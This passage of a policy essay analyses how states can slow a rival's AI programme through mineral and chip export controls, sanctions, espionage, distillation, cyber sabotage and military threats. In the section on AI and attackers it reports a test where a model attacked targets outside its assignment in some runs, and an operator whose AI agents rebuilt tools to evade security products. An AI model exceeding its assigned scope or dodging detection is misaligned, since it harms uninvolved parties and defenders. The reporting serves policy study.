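A choke point gives leverage only while the target can't replace the input, and using it encourages the target to find a replacement. Suppose losing a mineral for a year would cost its buyers $20 billion in lost production, and a refinery in a friendlier country would cost them an extra $2 billion over ten years. If the buyers think there is a 0.5% chance of a cut-off each year, their expected loss over ten years is about $1 billion, so they don't build the refinery. If a cut-off then leads them to raise their estimate to 5% a year, the expected loss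 becomes about $10 billion, and they build it. The supplier keeps its leverage during construction, which may be long enough to win a concession.

A threat can have the same effect. Iacoviello notes that Germany pursued self-sufficiency in the 1930s because it feared sanctions from the League of Nations. Gradual pressure is especially likely to backfire. Western governments tightened sanctions on Russia in steps from 2014 to 2022, which gave Russia time to find other suppliers and adapt its economy.

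Other countries can also replace the lost trade. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that China and India took close to 75% of Russia's crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26% in 2021. The sanctioning state can threaten those countries too, which can be powerful. In one study that Felbermayr and colleagues review, American pressure on third countries harmed Cuba's welfare more than the direct loss of trade with the United States did.

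### China's mineral controls

China controls a choke point in mineral refining. The best-known early case came in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim. Japanese companies soon reported that rare earth shipments from China had stopped. Beijing denied imposing an embargo, and scholars still disagree about whether it ordered one. Japan released the captain within days of the first reports, but shipments remained irregular for about two months. China was also putting other kinds of pressure on Japan, so the minerals may have had little to do with the release.

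China had already cut its export quotas for all buyers that summer. The prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold by mid-2011, then mostly fell back as manufacturers used less and new supplies appeared. Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer, and cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. That year, low prices helped bankrupt Molycorp, the company that had reopened the main American rare earth mine. China had lost part of the Japanese market, but it still dominated refining.

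The current controls began in 2023, when China started requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of both metals, antimony, and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many saw this as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology. Gallium and germanium prices outside China rose to more than double their pre-licensing level, but the United States did not withdraw its limits. American buyers still got antimony through Thailand and Mexico.

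China got more from its next attempt. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. By May its exports of rare earth magnets had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, European prices for dysprosium had roughly tripled, and some carmakers had stopped production lines. In June the two governments agreed that China would approve more licences and the United States would lift several recent restrictions, including one on chip design software. Magnet exports recovered over the summer.

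China announced much broader controls in October 2025. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), these covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a form of control the United States had long used for semiconductors. Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, and China then suspended the new controls for a year. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended for a year a new rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it.

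In both rounds, China got the United States to withdraw or suspend restrictions that were only weeks old, but not to end the chip controls that dated from 2022. This suggests that the mineral controls are better at stopping an American escalation than at reversing a policy Washington has committed to.

China has kept the threat in place by extending its suspensions for only two months at a time.

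| Chinese measure | What it restricts | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials going to the United States, with stricter reviews for graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but general licensing and a ban on sales to US military users remain |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force, with case-by-case licences |
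| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology and equipment, some battery and graphite materials, and certain foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The second suspension expires on the same day as the wider trade truce. In late November 2026 Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China, and Beijing said it reserved the right to respond. China is also developing the domestic institutions that Farrell and Newman consider necessary. *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, describes a shift toward tighter oversight of the whole supply chain. Licensing can also give Beijing a panopticon effect, because applicants may have to disclose who will use a mineral and for what.

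An AI processor is mostly silicon, but data centres use gallium compounds in power supplies and in the lasers that send data between machines. Germanium is used in optical fibre, and erbium in the amplifiers that strengthen signals over long distances. Yttrium coatings protect chipmakers' wafer-etching chambers and are also needed in gas turbines. Precision motors and some hard drives use magnets containing dysprosium. A shortage of these materials would mostly affect new equipment and spare parts.

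Nobody outside the companies knows how long their stocks would last. Some carmakers stopped production within about two months of the April 2025 controls, so they probably had only weeks of magnets in reserve. A larger stock need not be expensive. American manufacturers use roughly 20 tonnes of gallium a year, which would cost only $20 million even at $1,000 a kilogram. But the United States also imports gallium inside finished parts, so an American stockpile would not help if the foreign factories making those parts ran out.

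### American chip controls as a test of denial

The United States introduced broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, rather than stay only a couple of generations ahead. The controls therefore aimed to deny China the technology, and China could not end them by meeting any condition.

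Washington tightened the controls in stages. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just within the 2022 limits, so the United States lowered the limits in 2023. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines that year, and the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its controls in December 2024. Chinese companies stocked up when they expected new restrictions, much as Russia used the years between rounds of sanctions to prepare. But in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a strong but older chip, in return for a share of the revenue.

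There is good evidence that the controls made computing power scarcer for Chinese companies. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that its problem was the chip embargo, not money. Another sign is how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

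Renting leaves Chinese companies dependent on foreign data centres, so they would probably rent less if they could buy the best chips. But these figures do not measure the effect of the controls. Measuring that effect would require knowing how many chips China would have bought, and how much of its own chip industry it would have built, without the controls.

The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. Business Standard reports that observers saw Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as a major step toward closing the gap between open-weight models and the leading American ones. Chinese developers may have learned to do more with fewer chips, or they may have better chips than the controls allow. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's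 Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, the success of these models is evidence that enforcement is weak, not that the chips matter little, but a social media post is weak support for that conclusion.

It is uncertain how many chips are smuggled because smugglers hide their sales, and diverted chips can pass through several companies and countries. The best-known case in 2026 concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced criticism because his department had not put the company on its trade blacklist.

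China has also made progress with its own chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that a Chinese factory had made using a more advanced process than the controls were meant to allow. But China's AI chips have still relied partly on foreign components. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese chip designer after a component made by TSMC was found in a Huawei AI processor. Chinese factories also lack extreme ultraviolet machines and struggle to make enough advanced memory. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang has argued that the United States would benefit from selling China more chips. One argument for this is that Chinese buyers would have less reason to support domestic suppliers. But those buyers would also get more computing power sooner, and Beijing wants a domestic industry in any case.

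On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at the rental market for computing power. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), an exporter anywhere now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives the same figure.

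That is a small number by the standards of frontier AI, but enough for substantial training. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on a version of the H100 that Nvidia had adapted for China, which would take 750 such chips a little over five months. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting one large system between connected sites. However, it may not stop a company from running separate, smaller jobs at unconnected sites.

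The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data-centre operators must investigate who owns and controls their customers, which gives Washington information about those customers as well as the power to cut them off. Operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. The Institute for Progress attributes a quarter of China's capacity to remote access. Even perfect enforcement might not eliminate all of that access, because some customers will fall below the threshold and the department can approve applications case by case.

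### How often sanctions succeed

Researchers have mostly studied whether sanctions changed a government's policy, so their findings are a better guide to coercion than to denial. The economist Gary Clyde Hufbauer, in the main essay of the Cato Unbound collection, reports success in about a third of 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014. He counts an episode as successful if the sender achieved at least part of its goal and sanctions contributed substantially to the result. The category closest to denial is "military impairment", with 10 successes in 32 episodes (31%). For what he calls high policy goals, his table shows 15 successes in 53 episodes since 1970 (28%), although his text gives 22%.

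The overall success rate is probably too high for pressure between the United States and China. Hufbauer found success in 46% of episodes where relations had been cordial but only 18% where they had been antagonistic, and most of the successes in the antagonistic cases also involved force or the threat of it. When the United States acted alone, it succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970 and only 11 of 54 since.

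The political scientist Robert Pape thinks even these rates are far too high. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* summarises his 1997 review of an earlier version of the data, which had 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted only five of the 40. He attributed 18 to the direct or indirect use of force and found that in eight others the target never conceded. He classed another six as trade disputes and considered three too unclear to judge. Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of about 4%, and Pape considered three of the five trivial.

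Much of this dispute is about causation. If a country gives way under both sanctions and a military threat, Hufbauer can count the sanctions as a substantial contribution, while Pape asks whether they could replace force. Pape's test is more relevant to a state that plans to use economic pressure alone, but it may leave out a real benefit to a state that will combine that pressure with other measures.

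The success rate of sanctions also depends on how unfinished cases are counted. In the database that Felbermayr and colleagues use, about 40% of sanctions imposed to defend human rights ended in total or partial success, and about another 40% are still in place. Leaving out the unfinished cases raises the success rate to about two-thirds. The database also relies on official statements, often from the government that imposed the sanctions and would like to call them a success. It leaves out unofficial boycotts, which China has often used.

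All these figures could miss the main effect of sanctions if the threat of them changes behaviour. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this happened with nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s the US Congress made the threat of sanctions against nuclear proliferators credible. Since then, Miller finds, sanctions have failed to stop existing nuclear weapons programmes but have deterred other states from starting one. States that depended on the United States for trade and security had the most to lose, so they did not start programmes. Sanctions then fell mainly on isolated governments willing to bear them.

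This selection can make an effective policy look like a failure. Suppose 100 states consider a weapons programme, the threat of sanctions deters 80, and sanctions later stop one of the other 20. The success rate for imposed sanctions is 5%, but the policy has stopped 81 of the 100 states. Miller supports his argument with data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on American protection. Felbermayr and colleagues report a similar pattern for sanctions in general. Imposed sanctions work in about a quarter of cases, but the rate rises above half when threats are included.

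Miller's argument offers little hope of stopping a Chinese or American AI programme, because both are well under way and neither country depends on the other for its security. The argument applies better to smaller countries that host data centres for Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule allows Washington to respond to countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions. Malaysia's trade minister had said shortly before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If such governments act early to avoid punishment, the effect of the threat will not appear in lists of imposed sanctions.

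### Economic pressure on the five criteria

A government can announce a trade restriction in a day, but the restriction usually takes much longer to affect AI. China's magnet controls halted production at some car factories within two months, whereas a shortage of chipmaking parts would take longer to affect data centres. Economic pressure is therefore a poor choice for a state that thinks its rival is only months from a breakthrough, unless that state can cut off computing power the rival rents.

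American controls have probably limited China's computing power, but nobody has shown how many months they have added to the development of its models. There is no good evidence that China's mineral controls have delayed an American model. They have mainly won China concessions in trade talks. Such controls are also likely to cost the state that imposes them more than most sanctions research suggests. Felbermayr and colleagues find that these costs are usually small and short-lived, partly because large economies usually sanction smaller ones. The United States and China are much closer in size, and each can cut off something the other needs.

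Most economic pressure is visible, since companies can't obey a restriction they don't know about. That visibility makes it useful for bargaining. A government can disguise the pressure as customs delays or slow licensing, as Japan suspected in 2010, but it then loses some bargaining power.

Governments can formally lift trade restrictions quickly, as China's repeated suspensions show. The effects may last longer, because new mines, refineries and chip factories remain when trade resumes. Relief can also come too slowly to reward the target. Miller (2019) recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, with export credits and clear rules about what business is legal, so that sanctions remain useful in future disputes.

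Economic pressure is less likely to escalate than sabotage or attack, and the exchanges since 2022 have so far mostly led to more restrictions and then to negotiations. The risk would be higher if a state cut off something vital that its rival could not replace. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan's leaders went to war within months, while they still had fuel. Losing the oil had made Japan a declining power of the kind in Fearon's model.

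## Espionage, covert sabotage and cyberattack

Trade restrictions must be public to work, but a state can also act against a rival's AI in secret. Its spies and hackers may try to learn what the rival is doing, steal its results or damage its work, and each of these affects the race differently.

Espionage can calm a rivalry by changing what a government believes. By 1961, for example, satellite photographs had corrected Washington's inflated estimates of Soviet missiles. But a spy's report that a rival's breakthrough is real and close may remove the doubt that was keeping a government from acting.

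Theft narrows a lead without slowing the leader. In a hypothetical example, a leader needs 12 months to build each generation of models, while its rival needs 18 months and is nine months behind. Without theft, the rival will finish the next generation 15 months after the leader. If it steals the current model on the day the leader finishes it, both start on the next one together and the rival finishes six months after the leader, nine months sooner than it would have otherwise. But the rival is still slower, so the gap will keep growing unless it steals again or also takes the methods that make the leader fast.

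Sabotage slows the leader only until the leader finds and repairs the damage, and it gives the saboteur nothing it can use to build its own AI.

### Spying on AI and chip companies

The case best tested in court is that of a former Google engineer. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the US Justice Department indicted him in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on charges that included economic espionage. That charge requires only that the thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, so the conviction doesn't establish that Beijing ordered the theft.

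Most other accusations rest on intelligence that outsiders can't check. In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US officials believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, to gather information from Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Outlook India's *China Rejects Jensen Huang ‘Chinese Spy’ Allegations, Calls Claims A Smear* notes that nobody has independently verified the claims, and that no public evidence suggests Huang knowingly took part. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but said it had no reason to think trade secrets had leaked. China called the allegation "unsubstantiated". Yeni Şafak's *China slams 'groundless' report of spying on Nvidia's Jensen Huang* adds that officials had reportedly briefed Trump about a year earlier and that he chose not to act.

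The same newspaper also described a wider campaign by the ministry. According to Antena 3's *Cum face China rost de cipurile AI interzise de SUA* (How China gets hold of the AI chips banned by the US), a team reporting directly to the minister has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies buy and smuggle advanced chips, and collecting information about the industry. The sources were unnamed officials from several countries. In April 2026 the minister wrote publicly about deepening the struggle against foreign blockades, which supports the account of his aims but not the smuggling claim. If the account is right, China is using its spies largely to get around American export controls.

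Security companies can offer more technical evidence, because they see the attackers' tools and messages. In July 2025 the American company Proofpoint reported that three groups it considered aligned with China had tried to break into Taiwanese chip companies that spring. China's embassy in Washington replied that China opposes all cyberattacks. A year later another such group impersonated well-known experts to target AI specialists at American universities, think tanks and law firms, according to Proofpoint findings reported in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026). Google has also seen Chinese groups pursue proprietary AI research and models. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that the targets included government, military, healthcare and media organisations that use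 AI, as well as the companies that develop it.

Russia is active too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used the company's model, Claude, to spy on Ukrainian and European governments and on drone makers. The operator stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. Anthropic could watch part of the operation because it ran on the company's service. Anthropic linked the operator to a group that Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. Moscow routinely denies such accusations.

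Governments also accuse the United States of hacking. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time, on which communications, finance and power networks depend. The US government did not confirm the claim.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. But the companies' defences may not be strong enough to prevent one. RAND ranks the security of model weights on a five-level scale. The third level should stop criminals, but only the fifth should stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level three. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the report relied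 on two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. But Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against advanced state-backed hackers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

Guarding against theft might slow the leader, even though theft itself doesn't. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, says that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow the development of AI.

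### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by using distillation, which Toner (2026) explained to a US Senate committee as prompting one model to generate outputs that can train another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that use false accounts to distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms.

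In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. In its September report, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. It says it has high confidence in these attributions, but it has published descriptions of the traffic rather than the account records behind them.

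On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA backed the accusation in a joint advisory, which named those four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies think Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. The advisory describes the distillation as happening "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

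China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on the allegations. Chen and Li (2026) object in the state-run Global Times that the advisory gave no evidence. It is also somewhat awkward for American companies to complain about unauthorised use of their work. Fortune (2026) mentions Anthropic's accusation alongside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors over pirated books.

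It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped. Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone, and the American agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. But the number of exchanges only measures how much a company collected, not how much its models improved. Copying alone would leave a company behind, but it can combine what it copies with its own research, so US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that China can "never get ahead" by distilling is too strong.

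In October 2026 Anthropic said that new defences had cut the harvesting of Claude's outputs by 90% to 99%, which may provide a natural test of how much distillation matters. If Chinese models kept improving just as fast, distillation would look less important. But Chinese companies may have switched to harvesting another model, which would weaken the test. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's leading model, but notes that no public technical evidence confirms this. Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation.

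Anthropic expects attempts to copy its models to continue indefinitely, with each side adapting to the other, and says its defences have cost it significant revenue, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* (Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of copying its artificial intelligence). In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the US government can do much about the copying. Students, programmers and resellers in China pay for unauthorised access to American models, and AI companies can buy the resulting records of their conversations. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping its best model private, but it then gives up most of the income from that model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy the models it withholds from the public.

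### Intrusions that prepare for disruption

Some hackers appear to break into infrastructure so that their government can disrupt it later. The main Chinese example is the group Volt Typhoon. In February 2024, US agencies and several allies said that it had entered American communications, energy, transport and water networks, in some cases at least five years earlier. They inferred that it was preparing for disruption because its targets had little value for spying. Dragos, an industrial security company, reported that the group was still active in American utilities in 2025.

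China has publicly dismissed Volt Typhoon as an American invention. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an admission and a warning. If they were right, the intrusions were partly a way to influence Washington, which could work only if American officials knew about them.

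The recent American cases involved access rather than damage. Hackers went further in Poland on 29 December 2025, when they attacked about 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment but did not cut off electricity or heat. Polish investigators linked the attack to a group that Western governments tie to Russia's domestic security service. ESET, a Slovak security company, linked it instead to a group in Russian military intelligence.

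AI data centres depend on power and communications networks. A state with access to these networks could interrupt an AI project without entering the developer's own systems, but it would probably also cut off homes and hospitals.

### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the standard precedent for damaging a strategic programme through its computers. It made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz run at harmful speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted responsibility.

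Inspectors' reports suggest that Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Some may have failed for other reasons, since the design was unreliable. Officials in the Obama administration told the journalist David Sanger that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Barzashka (2013) disputed this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, pointing out that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the same period. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose by about 1,050 kilograms in the year to January 2010 and by about 1,500 kilograms the following year.

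The direct loss was probably small. Fewer than 5,000 centrifuges had been enriching uranium in 2009. If 1,000 of those stopped for six months, Iran would have lost a fifth of its output for half a year, or about five weeks of production. The delay could have reached two years only if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster and confusion about the broken machines held it back. That's possible, but nobody can observe how the programme would have grown without the attack.

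Even a short delay can matter if a government uses the time. Supporters of the Stuxnet operation argue that it gave sanctions time to work and made an Israeli air strike less likely. But Iran did not accept limits on enrichment until years later, after much heavier sanctions. Stuxnet also spread to computers in many other countries, which led to its discovery. Iran also invested in its own hackers. American officials blamed Iran, which denied involvement, for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

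### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, explains why covert cyber operations often achieve less than their planners hope. The attacker has to work inside a system that someone else designed and runs, without alerting the owner. It wants speed (short preparation), intensity (large effects) and control over what the operation affects and when, but improving one of these tends to weaken at least one of the others. More damage usually requires deeper access, which takes time to get and gives the owner more chances to notice. An attacker in a hurry understands the system less well and is more likely to fail or to hit something by mistake.

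His evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers after well over a year of preparation, and engineers restored it within hours. In 2017 a destructive program known as NotPetya did far more damage but escaped its creators' control. It spread from Ukraine around the world, including to Russian companies, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The trilemma describes a tendency, and one conflict is a narrow basis for it. The most successful operations may also be missing from the record because nobody has discovered them.

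An AI project with backups and several sites can be a difficult target. A state that wants to destroy a nearly finished model has to reach every copy of the weights file. If it has an independent 80% chance of reaching each copy undetected, it has a 33% chance of reaching all five copies and an 11% chance of reaching all ten. Waiting for access to every copy delays the attack, but acting sooner leaves the developer a copy to restart from. These figures overstate the developer's protection if one employee or administrative system can reach every copy. A backup disconnected from the network therefore adds more protection than another copy on it.

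Interrupting a model's training is easier than erasing the model but achieves less. Developers save their progress regularly, so an interruption loses them only the work since the last save and the time needed for repairs. A second site helps only if it has enough spare chips to take over. Damaging specialised equipment that takes months to replace could cause a much longer delay, but it requires more preparation, and the owner would notice at once.

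The saboteur could instead try to make the model slightly worse without anyone noticing. This might last longest, but a small flaw does little harm and testing is likely to reveal a large one. Discovery of the flaw could do more harm than the flaw itself, because a developer that no longer trusts its data or machines might stop work to check everything. That delay would depend on the developer's caution, which the saboteur can't control.

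### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

AI could ease the trilemma by doing the slow parts of an intrusion faster. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI had shortened that estimate to less than five months, and the newest models were ahead of even that trend. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is better evidence about weakly protected networks than about a leading AI laboratory.

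Real attackers already use such tools. Google says some have automated large parts of an intrusion, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). In December 2026 US officials told the *New York Times* that hackers tied to China had used an AI tool to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The Chinese embassy called such claims disinformation for political purposes, according to the Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The Russian operator in Anthropic's report had AI agents watch for security products that recognised its tools and then rebuild the tools until they were no longer recognised, so each new defence protected the victims for less time.

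AI systems that speed up cyberattacks may also make them harder to control. In September 2026, AISI reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, perhaps partly because it was less able to finish such an attack. A government that used a system like this for sabotage could hit a hospital or a third country without intending to.

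Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. They know their own systems and can test them openly, and American companies get the strongest American models before China does. Distillation erodes that head start. Anthropic claims that the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, copied cyber abilities from American models while developing the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Some defences will also take years to replace. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that unreleased models found flaws in some of the mathematics behind online encryption. US officials said the danger was not immediate, but spies can store encrypted files now and read them later.

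Faster intrusion probably helps espionage more than sabotage. A spy succeeds once the files are out, so breaking in faster helps directly. The delay from sabotage depends on how long repairs take, which faster intrusion does not increase.

### Telling sabotage from an accident

Large AI training runs often break down even without sabotage. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and the chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful work. A saboteur could have hidden ten more interruptions among these, but they would have caused almost no delay. To cause a serious delay, a saboteur would have had to do something unusual enough for Meta to investigate.

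An investigation may still not settle whether a fault was sabotage, and what the victim concludes will depend partly on what it already believed. Suppose a fault is twice as likely if someone is sabotaging the project as if nobody is. A developer that had put the chance of sabotage at 5% should raise it to about 10%. During a crisis over Taiwan it might have started at 40%, and the same fault would raise that to 57%. A government could therefore blame its rival for an ordinary breakdown during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous, and dismiss real sabotage as bad luck in quieter times.

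Even when it is clear who caused the damage, it may be hard to establish intent or state involvement. In December 2024 the tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor across the seabed and damaged a power cable and several data cables between Finland and its neighbours. Finland seized the ship and prosecuted three officers, who said the damage was accidental. A court dismissed the case in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

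The hack of Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped the carmaker's production from September until mid-October and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. A group apparently made up of Western teenagers claimed responsibility, but investigators later pointed to Russian hackers. Uren doubts that the Russian government directed them. He adds that a state can protect criminals, encourage them to attack certain industries or give them a specific target, and that nobody knows which of these, if any, happened here.

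AI makes cyberattacks harder to attribute. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign that a state is behind an attack, because individuals can now run operations that recently needed a skilled team. Investigators still have other evidence, such as the choice of targets or intercepted messages. But governments often keep the best evidence secret to protect their sources, so the accused state can reply, as China usually does, that the accusation is unproven.

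### Rating covert action

The speed of covert action depends mostly on whether the attacking state already has access. Distillation can start soon after a company releases a model, while sabotage may take years to prepare. A state already inside a rival's networks could act within hours, so a government that expects to need sabotage has a reason to break in long before it decides to carry it out.

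There is no public evidence that sabotage has delayed any country's AI programme, so every estimate of the delay relies on analogy. For a well-defended project with good backups, a delay of weeks or a few months seems more plausible than the two years American officials claimed for Stuxnet. Theft delays the leader only to the extent that the extra security it prompts slows work. But theft can still shrink the lead by several months, and a state that wants to catch up may care more about that than about slowing its rival.

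Covert action is the least visible hostile option at first, but victims often discover it eventually. Theft and physical damage are irreversible. A state can withdraw from a network it has hacked, but it will struggle to prove that it has left, so offering to withdraw is worth little in a negotiation.

Governments generally tolerate spying, and the accusations of 2025 and 2026 led mostly to denials, prosecutions and threats of trade measures. In June 2026, the US government reportedly held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Sabotage carries a greater risk of escalation, especially if it damages civilian infrastructure or if the victim sees it as the first stage of a war. The victim may also retaliate against the wrong state, or mistake an accident for sabotage and retaliate for that.

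## Military signalling and physical attack

A state can also use its armed forces openly against a rival's AI, either by threatening force or by striking the facilities and suppliers that the rival needs.

### Why threats are hard to believe

A government willing to fight wants its rival to know it. But a bluffing government would say the same things, so the rival has little reason to believe either. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, describes the leader's problem as finding a statement that only resolved leaders would make.

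*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a threat credible. Sinking costs means paying in advance for something expensive, such as mobilising troops, so the money is spent whatever the rival does next. Tying hands means arranging to suffer later for backing down, as a public ultimatum does if voters would punish a retreat.

Suppose that stopping a rival's AI project is worth 10 to a fearful government and 4 to a relaxed one, and that a war would certainly stop the project but cause either government losses of 7. The fearful government would fight because it would gain 3 overall, while the relaxed one would back down because it would lose 3. If the fearful government gives up 5 to mobilise, the rival can believe that it would fight, because a relaxed government wouldn't give up 5 for something worth 4.

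The fearful government could instead make a public threat and lose 5 only if it backed down. If the rival gives in, the government keeps the full 10 instead of 5. But a relaxed government could make the same threat, and if the rival resisted, that government would now fight, since losing 3 in a war is better than losing 5 by backing down. In Fearon's model, too, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Nobody in the model bluffs with either kind of signal. Fearon admits that real leaders sometimes do, and that this is a puzzle.

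Slantchev objects that most military moves do both, because they cost money and make victory more likely. Imagine a state that wants an island worth 10 and has a 40% chance of winning a fight for it that would cost 5. Fighting is worth 4 − 5 = −1, so the state would back down. If it moves forces into the area and raises its chance to 70%, fighting is worth 2, so it would no longer back down. This doesn't depend on voters, so an autocracy can tie its hands as well as a democracy can.

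In Slantchev's model, the risk of war is greatest when a state cares moderately about the issue in dispute. A state that cares little doesn't mobilise, and one that cares a great deal mobilises so heavily that its opponent gives up. A state in between may mobilise enough to make itself willing to fight but not enough to make its opponent yield. The two then go to war even though each knows the other is willing to fight.

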